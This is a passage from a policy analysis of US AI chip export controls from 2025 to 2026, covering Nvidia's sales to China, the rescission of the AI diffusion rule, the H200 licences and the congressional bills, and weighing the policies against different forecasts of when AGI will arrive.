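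Conditions matter because a chip gives Washington little leverage once it has shipped, since it keeps working even if the buyer and Washington fall out. Washington can still withhold the next generation of chips, repairs and software updates, but its influence lasts only as long as the buyer wants to upgrade and has no other supplier. Each threat to cut off a customer also gives that customer a reason to find one. America keeps more control when an American company runs the data centre, because the company can stop the service. Carnegie Endowment (2025) distinguishes control, promotion and leverage as goals of AI export policy. These goals conflict here, because the terms that give Washington leverage also make its offer less attractive. Sacks accepted some of this drawback, as he wanted sales abroad to come with security requirements, according to Inside Trade's *White House adviser* (2025).

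China is the hardest case for the argument. The Bit Times' *Sacks* (2025) reports Huang's figures that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He calls this proof that export controls failed. The fall does support the claim that buyers without access to American chips turn to other suppliers, but part of it was unavoidable once Washington banned Nvidia's best products.

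Lifting the controls would not necessarily bring Nvidia's Chinese customers back. In September 2025, when Washington was willing to license the H20, Beijing told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips. Nvidia had once held 95 percent of the Chinese market, but that gave America no power to prevent this. Huang said this was because China would not take degraded chips, but the H200 is the same chip Nvidia sells elsewhere, and large numbers of them were still sitting in Hong Kong a year later.

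Beijing's behaviour gives some support to Krishnan's argument that Nvidia's sales in China take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress. Axios suggested that Beijing might have come to the same view. If so, it will not let those sales continue for long. It can admit American chips when Chinese developers are short of them and shut them out when Huawei can supply enough, so China would benefit from the chips without becoming very dependent on American technology.

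American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* argues that earlier American sales to China always led to technology transfer, rapid gains for favoured Chinese companies and the loss of American leadership. "Always" may be too strong, since Nvidia held nearly the whole Chinese market for AI chips before the controls. Still, Huang needs an example of a Chinese industry that stayed dependent on an American supplier after Beijing had decided to replace that supplier, and the 2025 purchases are a poor one.

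### What Nvidia stands to gain

Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Licensed Hopper sales to China brought in $2.4 billion, about 2 percent of the quarter's revenue. Huang once valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, which would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's annual revenue at the current rate.

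ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that accepts controls on sales to the Chinese military, calls cutting American companies off from the entire Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". But the fourth step of the argument, in which sales pay for the next chip, is weak for Nvidia at present. In the same quarter it spent $28.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks, nearly 12 times what it earned from those Chinese sales. With that much spare cash, Nvidia is not designing worse chips because it lacks Chinese customers. The Trump administration did not treat the money as vital either, since in 2025 it demanded 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China. Axios called that demand inconsistent with the administration's focus on market share.

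Huang owns about 3.6 percent of Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia, vows to be 'a better CEO'* (2026). That stake would be worth $180 billion at the $5 trillion valuation Nvidia reached in October 2025. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, said in December 2025 that he did not consider Huang an "objective, credible source" on sales to China. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang's five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia's next steps* connects Huang's recent praise of open models with Nvidia's interest in keeping CUDA relevant.

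Nvidia has recently softened its position on export controls. On 30 November 2026, shortly before lawmakers were due to question CEO Jensen Huang about chip smuggling, the company said it trusted Congress and the administration to decide which chips could go to "countries of concern", and in what quantities (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling*). Three days later, Huang told the Senate that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026), but he still argued that AI development worldwide should rely on American technology. The concession on China put little expected revenue at risk, because Nvidia had already left Chinese data-centre chips out of its $130 billion revenue forecast for the following quarter.

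## The diffusion rule and its rescission in 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued a rule that required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, suggested the rule might be the most ambitious use of technology for statecraft in modern history. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

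### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) divided the world into three groups, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* calls tiers:

- Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Companies based there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass them on.
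- Tier 2 was everyone else outside the arms-embargoed group, from Poland and Switzerland to India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. Most buyers there needed a licence, and BIS limited how many chips it would approve.
- Tier 3 was Macau and the 22 arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, including China. BIS left its strict rules for them as they were.

BIS chose the allies based on whether a government had measures to prevent chips from being diverted to other countries, and whether its companies were likely to use AI in ways that served common security interests. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list. BIS put Poland and Portugal in the middle tier, although both are in NATO.

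A middle-tier country could get chips by several routes, including a national allocation of 790 million TPP through the end of 2027. TPP is the performance score that BIS uses for chips. Based on the conversion in The Vanguard USA, an H100 scores about 16,000, so the allocation was equivalent to about 49,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its limit and refuse them afterwards. It could double the limit for a government that gave Washington security assurances.

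Small orders needed no licence. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, directly from an exporter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) offered far more chips to data-centre owners it had vetted, which it called validated end users. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists what BIS would check, including ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff. A company that qualified in one country could have about 40,000 H100s there at the start of 2025 and about 317,000 in 2027, on top of the national allocation.

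Companies based in allied countries could apply for a single authorisation covering most of the world. They could then place up to a quarter of their AI computing power outside the allied group, with no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

### What Brazil could have imported

Before the diffusion rule, Brazil could import as many of these chips as it could pay for. The table shows how many it could have had by the end of 2027 under the rule, based on invented but plausible assumptions.

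| Route | Assumption | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| National allocation | Brazil gives no special assurances | 49,000 |
| Small orders | Ten buyers take the maximum in each of three years | 50,000 |
| Vetted Brazilian operator | One company qualifies and uses its full allocation | 317,000 |
| Vetted American cloud company | It owns 1 million H100s and puts 7 percent in Brazil | 70,000 |

That came to about 486,000 H100s, but only about 99,000 if no vetted operator built in Brazil. The national allocation alone, counted in H100s, was about a fifth of the number of chips in xAI's Colossus in June 2025. It would have covered fewer than 15,000 of Nvidia's B300s, because each has more than three times the processing power of an H100.

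The national limit was partly a way to make companies accept American security conditions. BIS acknowledged this, writing that the allocations would encourage companies to qualify as validated end users. The example also shows why Anthropic wanted a lower threshold for small orders, since ten buyers could together import as much as the whole national allocation, and a smuggler could try to do the same through ten shell companies.

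BIS set the allocations for vetted national operators about 12 months behind the cluster it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models. The allocation for the second quarter of 2026 equaled about 168,000 H100s, which implies that BIS expected a leading cluster of that size in the second quarter of 2025. That forecast looks low, because Colossus already held about 230,000 chips by then, some of them newer than the H100. The lag would have been longer than BIS intended unless it raised the allocations.

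### The control on model weights

BIS also restricted the export of weights, the numbers set during training that make up the finished model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's permission and more easily remove its safeguards.

The control applied to closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if training had taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. BIS would normally refuse to license exports of these weights outside the allied group. A company based in an allied country could still store them in a middle-tier country if the data centre met certain security standards. The control also covered models made abroad if they were trained on chips subject to American rules.

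BIS exempted models with published weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. It knew of no such model that had crossed the threshold. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since a hostile government would have no reason to steal a model worse than one it could download. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

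Customers could still use the models over the internet. A hospital in São Paulo could send questions to the best American model, even if the developer could not keep a copy of that model in Brazil.

### Was the rule a bet on AGI?

BIS justified the rule by citing intelligence assessments that AI could support cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and help people without expertise make weapons of mass destruction. It did not mention AGI, but it expected models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to make such activities significantly easier. BIS argued that keeping the largest clusters and the best models' weights in fewer places would give the government time to understand each generation of models, and developers time to work on safeguards, before the technology spread.

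That argument assumes that AI becomes more dangerous as developers use more compute, and BIS said openly that it relied on this connection. The argument does not depend on AI matching people at nearly all cognitive work, because a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen without being able to do most jobs.

In *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden White House also called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails", a statement Nvidia could have endorsed. But the administration thought the United States could get other countries to use American technology while rationing the chips.

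Henry Farrell, the political scientist who writes Programmable Mutter, saw five bets behind the rule:

1. More compute makes more powerful AI, and developers cannot do without the best chips.
2. AGI is close, so a short lead could turn into a lasting one.
3. Export controls can actually keep the chips from China.
4. BIS has the staff and information systems to run a worldwide scheme.
5. The Trump administration will keep the rule.

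The Biden administration lost the last of these bets four months later, when the Trump administration dropped the rule. Farrell's evidence for the bet on AGI was the Amodei and Pottinger op-ed and the unnamed US official's remark that "every minute counts". The official also spoke of being in "a critical window". Farrell presented the link as an inference about what officials believed, writing that assumptions like those in the op-ed "are likely what explains" the first remark.

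Some features of the rule fit his reading. BIS set allocations only for 2025 to 2027, the years in which Amodei expected powerful AI to arrive, and a 12-month lag matters most if a year's head start could be decisive. But BIS said it chose those dates because it wanted companies to be able to plan three years ahead and thought the industry was changing too quickly to set limits for later years, which it intended to decide in annual reviews. It also gave companies until January 2026 to meet the security standards for storing weights abroad, a slow schedule for anyone who expected AGI in 2026 or 2027.

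Farrell also quoted Bloomberg's report that the broader goal was for the United States and its allies to always have more computing power than everyone else. The word "always" does not suggest that officials had a particular year in mind.

The bet on compute is explicit in the rule, but the evidence for a bet on AGI comes mainly from one official's remarks. Farrell's argument is stronger as a claim about when the rule would be worthwhile. The rule's problems would have grown over time, as countries in the middle tier looked for other suppliers and BIS struggled to track chips around the world. Most of those problems would arrive too late to matter much if AGI came in 2027, but if it came in 2040, Washington would have annoyed its partners for 15 years to protect a lead that other countries had plenty of time to close. Farrell was confident that AGI was not close, but he granted that if he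 was wrong, the United States would only have to stay ahead "for just long enough".

### Who fought over it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had received 67 comments on the rule by mid-May 2025, but companies made much of their argument in public statements. Nvidia opposed the rule from the start. Oracle, which rents out computing power, warned that the rule would hand most of the world market to Chinese competitors. Microsoft's complaint was narrower. Its president, Brad Smith, wanted to keep the security conditions but drop the limits on quantity for middle-tier countries. This would have suited Microsoft, which had the money and staff to meet almost any security condition.

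The European Commission objected that the rule treated EU members differently from one another. It argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk.

These objections all concern markets and alliances, and they are equally strong whether AGI is two years away or 20. Anthropic was the company that raised timelines, citing the possibility of powerful AI by 2027 in its March submission to the White House as a reason to keep the rule and tighten parts of it.

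On 30 April Anthropic publicly repeated its support for the rule and said smugglers had hidden chips in a fake pregnancy bump and among live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as tall tales and said China already had half of the world's AI researchers.

Nvidia did not answer the forecast, so the two companies never really argued about timing. Nvidia's point about researchers also helps Anthropic's case more than Nvidia seems to have noticed. If China has all the talent it needs, chips are more likely to hold its developers back. AI Futures Project reached roughly the same conclusion from its own model.

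### The announcement of 13 May

The Trump administration dropped the rule after a week of promises to change it, according to AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The Commerce Department said the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status" (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to repeal it formally and issue a replacement later.

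None of these reasons depends on when AGI arrives. An official who expected it in 2027 could have agreed with the diplomatic complaint and simply moved Poland into the top tier. Sacks did argue against a rapid take-off, but his clearest post on this came three months later, so it is weak evidence for why the administration acted in May.

Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued with the announcement. One concerned Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. American rules forbid people to buy, use or service goods they know were made or shipped in violation of export controls. BIS suspected that Huawei's chips were such goods, because factories had probably used American technology without permission to make them.

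In the first version of the announcement, BIS said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within days it published a revised version that only alerted companies to "the risks" of using them. A data-centre owner in Malaysia, for example, now faced a legal risk instead of a certain violation. Even the softer warning served the technology-stack argument, since it made Huawei's chips less attractive just as Washington was making Nvidia's easier to buy.

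Another document dealt with American chips that train or run Chinese AI models. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that BIS relied on its catch-all controls, which can require a licence based on how the buyer plans to use an item. The remaining document described how companies could spot customers who might divert chips to China.

The research company Kharon took the three documents as a sign that the administration was aiming more narrowly at Chinese access. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) noted that, in practice, sales to most countries faced fewer limits but companies had to do more to check their customers. Relying on companies to recognise suspicious customers was a weaker barrier than limiting how many chips could enter a country.

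### The Gulf agreements

Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement. Nvidia agreed that day to supply Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, with an initial 18,000 Blackwell chips. Two days later the American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement under which the United Arab Emirates could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

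One year of such imports would have been more than ten times the H100s that the diffusion rule allotted to a middle-tier country for three years. The actual difference was smaller, because under the rule vetted operators had their own allocations and American cloud companies could also build in the Gulf. The Biden administration would have allowed much of this construction, but with published limits and a standard list of conditions.

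The chips also arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. Chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had needed licences since the October 2023 rule, and dropping the diffusion rule did not change that. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for Humain and the Emirati company G42. If those chips were B300s, each company could receive about as much computing power as 117,000 H100s. Under Biden's diffusion rule, which the administration had rejected as a burden on American companies, a vetted operator could have had nearly the same amount, about 119,000, at the start of 2026.

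It went further in July 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) names buyers in the Emirates that can receive advanced chips without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, whose approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI

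Other buyers can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide. The arrangement resembles the Biden administration's list of vetted operators, except that the supplement does not limit how many chips approved buyers can receive. The expiry date gives the US government some leverage over G42's future purchases, but not over the chips already in Abu Dhabi.

### Eighteen months without a formal repeal

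The diffusion rule remained a regulation because an agency cannot repeal one with a press release. BIS planned to rescind parts of it and write a "more streamlined framework", according to a regulatory agenda quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS sent a rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later.

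Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine the announcement. On 12 May 2026, GAO decided that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, because it applied to everyone and lifted legal duties from whole industries (Pillsbury 2026). The Commerce Department should therefore have sent it to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it. GAO cited Commerce's statement that its action would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace" as evidence that the order was more than an internal instruction to staff.

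The administration had told exporters to ignore a rule that was still law, and the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation. Pillsbury's lawyers advised companies to keep checking their sales against the rule.

BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, as part of its rule on rented computing power. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS replaced the worldwide licence requirement with more targeted controls and removed the small-order exception, the scheme for vetted data centres and the control on model weights. The new controls have no national allocations and focus on countries and customers that BIS thinks might help China.

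The United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* had set out three possibilities for what would follow the rule: no new worldwide scheme, a revised framework based on risk, or a blanket rule from which countries could negotiate individual exemptions. The outcome is closest to the risk-based framework, although the United Arab Emirates got something like a negotiated exemption.

### What the rescission changed for China

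American companies were no freer to sell advanced chips to China after 13 May 2025, because the diffusion rule had not changed the bans of 2022 and 2023, which did not depend on it. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters still needed licences for about 40 countries, and for companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent company was in China.

The rescission made it easier for Chinese developers to access chips outside China. The national allocations would have limited how many chips middle-tier countries such as Malaysia could hold, and so how many were available to smuggle or rent. Allied buyers who used the licence exemption would also have had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) includes a BIS warning to cloud providers that they could become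 accomplices in an export violation if they helped a customer from outside the allied group train such a model.

These restrictions applied to training the largest models, so a Chinese company could still have rented chips for inference or smaller training runs. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls it "less settled" whether Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in other countries between the rescission and November 2026.

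Those 18 months matter a great deal to someone who expects AGI in 2027 or 2028. A developer that rents chips does not have to wait for delivery and installation. If it needs six to 18 months to build a model, it could have rented computing power in late 2025 and finished one between mid-2026 and mid-2027. It is hard to say how much of this the diffusion rule would have prevented, because a vetted operator in Malaysia could have held more than 300,000 H100s by 2027 under the rule, and BIS would have had to notice who was renting them.

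## Licensing chips for China, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, a few weeks before it abandoned the diffusion rule, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China. Over the next eight months it allowed the H20 again, claimed a share of the revenue, refused to allow sales of Blackwell chips and then approved the H200, which has about six times the H20's processing power. The reasons officials gave had much more to do with markets than with AGI.

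### The H20, banned and allowed again

In March, Anthropic had told the White House that powerful AI might arrive by 2027 and asked for a restriction on the H20. The ban followed a month later, but that does not show that the forecast persuaded anyone. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also strongly supported the ban, for reasons that did not depend on when powerful AI would arrive.

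When the administration lifted the ban in July, Moolenaar protested in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, described in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*. He argued that the H20 should be judged against the best chip China could make in large numbers, rather than the best American chips, and that it was well ahead of that Chinese chip. On paper, Huawei's 910C had about five times the H20's processing power, so his case relied on the H20's fast memory and on how few chips Huawei could produce.

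Moolenaar proposed a limit that would stay just ahead of what Chinese factories could make. The limit would rise as Huawei improved, regardless of how capable AI had become. It would still be low if AGI arrived in 2027, but by 2038 it might allow sales of very powerful chips. He also warned that China could use H20s to build strong models and give them away to win global market share. Sacks and Krishnan also measured success by market share, but they supported sales.

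In August 2025 Trump said that Nvidia and its main American rival, AMD, had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from high-end chips sold to China in return for export licences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials objected to trading national security decisions for revenue, and says Congress may want to examine whether the government has the authority to take the money.

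The fee does little to support either side's argument. A Chinese developer can train the same model on an H20 whether or not the US government collects the fee. If Nvidia passes the fee on to its customers, Huawei's chips become relatively cheaper, which is the opposite of what supporters of the technology-stack argument want.

### Blackwell refused, the H200 approved

In November 2025 Trump ruled out selling China the most advanced chips, which then meant Blackwell. On 8 December he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, one generation older, and that the government would collect 25 percent. AMD and Intel would get permission to sell similar chips.

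According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials had come to believe that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead. This plan is sensible if the contest lasts several chip generations, but less reassuring to someone who expects AGI in 2027 or 2028, because a developer can replace a B300 with three or four H200s.

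Most critics did not mention AGI either. In Free Malaysia Today's *Trump’s green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025), Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the idea that the H200 could keep China dependent on American chips "a delusion". He expected Beijing to keep building a domestic industry, with the ultimate goal of bankrupting Nvidia. James Mulvenon, whose research helped persuade the first Trump administration to sanction SMIC, also thought China had no intention of relying on Nvidia, but concluded that the decision would matter less than other critics feared. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, worried that the chips would reach the Chinese military.

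Baker's objection is the most damaging to the administration because it accepts the administration's goal. Neither Baker's objection nor Amodei's version of it depends on when AGI arrives.

Trump may also have had reasons unrelated to AI. China had restricted exports of rare earths, minerals that American manufacturers need, and he could offer chip sales in return for easing those restrictions. He made the H200 decision after a summit with President Xi Jinping.

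### How a chip gets to China under the January rule

BIS turned the announcement into a regulation on 15 January 2026. The case-by-case review of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X applies only to exports from the United States, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes. Because Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, each one has to make a detour:

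1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia ships it to the United States.
2. Nvidia pays a 25 percent tariff. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) explains that the tariff applies to certain chips that are not meant for use in the United States.
3. An independent American laboratory checks the chip's performance and security.
4. Nvidia exports it to a licensed Chinese buyer that has its own procedures for screening customers.

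The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government collects the money when the chip enters the country. If an H200's price is close to the H100 price implied by Anthropic's figures, the chip would cost about $24,000 and the tariff would be about $6,000.

The exporter must also show that the sale will not take manufacturing capacity away from American customers. Financial Express reports that an exporter's shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the quantity it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States.

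The cap limits China's share of these chips but not the number it can buy. If American customers bought 6 million, China could buy 3 million. The cap offers some protection if the ratio between the two countries' compute matters most, but much less if China needs only a fixed number of chips.

### "A bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea"

Five days after the rule took effect, Amodei criticized the H200 sales at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes an interview in which he called the sales "crazy" and said they were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

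The comparison makes sense only alongside his forecast that month that AI might be one to two years from building its own successor. A nuclear weapon is dangerous on the day it arrives, while an H200 is a general-purpose part that developers also use to run chatbots and recommend videos. Producing a leading model takes many thousands of H200s and a year or more of work. But if those chips will soon run the equivalent of millions of Nobel-level scientists, selling them in bulk might justify the comparison.

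Kessler had already argued for the administration that the sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Huang answered for Nvidia in April, telling Patel that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Both men were talking about who would supply the world's AI industry. They did not address Amodei's concern about what a Chinese developer could do with the chips within a few years, so they gave people who share his forecast no reason to change their minds.

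In Congress, Republicans were among the strongest critics. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told a January hearing that if Nvidia sold its chips freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race". Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that lawmakers and witnesses at the hearing feared more American chips would speed up China's AI and military programmes, though they did not think China was about to take the lead. The day after Amodei's interview, Mast's committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, over the objections of Nvidia and the White House.

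### What Washington approved and what China received

In November 2026 Mast published the Commerce Department's licensing records. By 11 May BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips to companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications. That was about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026).

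The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. These four companies, which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military, account for 31 percent of the total. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that McGuire called that share "astonishing" and doubted that Commerce had carried out a serious security review. BIS replied that the January rule had added substantial security requirements.

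An approval is only permission to ship, and very few chips moved at first:

- By May, Nvidia and AMD had delivered none of the approved chips.
- In July, Kessler told Mast's committee that shipments had begun but were very few.
- Between late July and 25 October, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China.
- On 17 November, during the 11 days when Huang was out of his job, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

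At $24,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 100,000 H200s. The figure is rough because Nvidia did not say how much of the revenue came from the H200. It is plausible, though, because several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 of the chips each, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

The 600,000 H200s that Reuters found waiting in Hong Kong are harder to explain. They would be worth about $14 billion, so Nvidia cannot have included most of them in its $2.4 billion of sales. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists about 225,000 of the chips BIS had approved by May as AMD's. That leaves at most 655,000 for Nvidia, so the chips in Hong Kong would be nearly all the H200s approved. Nvidia says the approvals came with strict conditions and describes its shipments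 as "limited", which fits the sales figure much better than the reported stockpile.

Beijing decided how many chips entered China. Soon after Trump's announcement, Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for, and considered letting companies import them only if they also bought Chinese chips. By mid-January Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, an awkward admission from the administration's main advocate of using chip sales to hold Huawei back. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cites a headline that describes this as China outfoxing the American strategy. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, likewise said that China had largely refused the chips even before Nvidia stopped sending them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*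 (2026).

On 20 November, the day after Mast released the records, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. "The proper chip restrictions are in place," he told CNBC, adding that the government had curbed remote access. He was referring to that week's rule on rented data centres, which the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed BIS to write.

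Bessent's confidence is reasonable as a judgment about how many H200s were reaching China that week. But the January rule was still in force, and separate decisions by Nvidia and Beijing were keeping the chips out. Either could reverse its decision quickly, and for someone who expects AGI in 2028, a reversal in early 2027 would come at the worst time.

### What the approved chips would add

The effect of these sales on Chinese compute depends on whether one counts the chips that Nvidia sold, the chips that BIS approved or the chips that the companies asked to sell. The estimates below rest on four assumptions:

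1. Each chip counts as one H100. The H200 has the same processor. The MI325X may count for up to 1.3, since JD Supra (2026) puts the rule's ceiling at a TPP of 21,000 and an H100 scores about 16,000.
2. China already has compute equal to 2.8 million H100s, as ChinaTalk estimated, or 4.6 million, as IFP did.
3. The new chips add to that total and do not replace capacity that Chinese companies would otherwise have rented or smuggled.
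4. Efficiency improves either fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, or 1.68-fold, his team's older estimate.

The last assumption is that efficiency improves fourfold a year. At that rate, gaining 19 percent from efficiency would take about six weeks, so a developer with 19 percent more compute is about six weeks ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

| Chips | Number | Increase in Chinese compute | Time gained at fourfold a year | Time gained at 1.68-fold a year |
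|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sold by October 2026 (rough estimate) | 100,000 | 2–4% | About a week | 2–4 weeks |
| Approved by May 2026 | 880,000 | 19–31% | 6–10 weeks | 4–6 months |
| Requested | 3.4 million | 74–121% | 5–7 months | 13–18 months |

The approved chips would have provided as much computing power as Huawei's entire 2026 output, which Epoch AI also estimates at 880,000 H100-equivalents. They would have reduced but not eliminated the 12- to 24-month US lead that Anthropic hopes for. The requested chips could have eliminated most or all of that lead under the slower estimate of efficiency gains.

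The national total of 880,000 chips would also have been split among Chinese developers. Tencent's 150,000 would still have been about two-thirds as many as xAI had in Colossus in June 2025, enough for the company to train a much larger model than before.

The chips that Nvidia sold made little difference under any of these assumptions. Amodei was warning about a policy with no fixed ceiling, and the gap between 100,000 chips and 3.4 million was largely due to slow licensing and to Beijing. Nvidia says that review and licensing took more than half a year. That delay is a large part of the time left if AGI arrives in 2027, but a small part if it arrives in 2040.

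### The GAIN AI and SAFE Chips bills

Critics in Congress wanted limits that the president could not lift alone. The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have given American buyers first refusal on chips without banning any sale outright. In a shortage, American developers could have bought the whole supply, leaving none for China, but the bill would have had little effect once supply caught up with demand.

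Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried in 2025 to pass a measure directing the most advanced chips to American companies as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against the measure with White House support, and Congress left it out. A year later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Banks at a Senate hearing that American companies should get the most advanced chips. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting a bill to that effect, and Huang said he did not know its details.

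Six senators from both parties introduced the SAFE Chips Act on 4 December 2025, four days before Trump approved the H200. U.S. Congress' *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would require the Commerce Secretary to deny every licence for advanced data-centre chips bound for China and other adversary countries, or for companies based there, wherever those companies operate. It counts a chip as advanced if its TPP is 4,800 or more, so it would cover the H200, whose TPP is more than three times that. Officials could not change the thresholds for 30 months, and after that they would have to brief Congress on how a change would affect leading Chinese AI companies before making it.

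If Congress had passed the bill immediately, the thresholds would have stayed fixed until June 2028, through most of the period in which Amodei and Anthropic expect powerful AI to arrive. The sponsors did not argue from that forecast. Senator Pete Ricketts, the Nebraska Republican who led them, said the United States was ahead in AI largely because it dominated the world's compute (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act*, 2025).

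Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. The SAFE Chips Act was still with the Senate Banking Committee in June. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) lists three chip bills in the Senate's version of the new defence bill, and the SAFE Chips Act is not among them. The three are the Chip Security Act, which deals with smuggling; the Match Act, which would press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment; and the AI Overwatch Act, which Banks now champions in place of GAIN. On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include the three bills, but Congress still had to pass the defence bill.

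Eastland describes the AI Overwatch Act as banning sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell for at least 18 months. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, instead describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips, perhaps because they saw a different draft. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would end in June 2028, which is early for anyone who takes Anthropic's forecast of 2028 seriously.

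As Eastland describes it, the ban would also not cover the H200. BIS already has a presumption of denying licences for Blackwell chips, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not have them, so the bill would mainly stop him or his officials from changing their minds. Of the two bills aimed at sales to China, only the SAFE Chips Act would end the H200 licences that Amodei called crazy.

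## Measuring the gap between American and Chinese models

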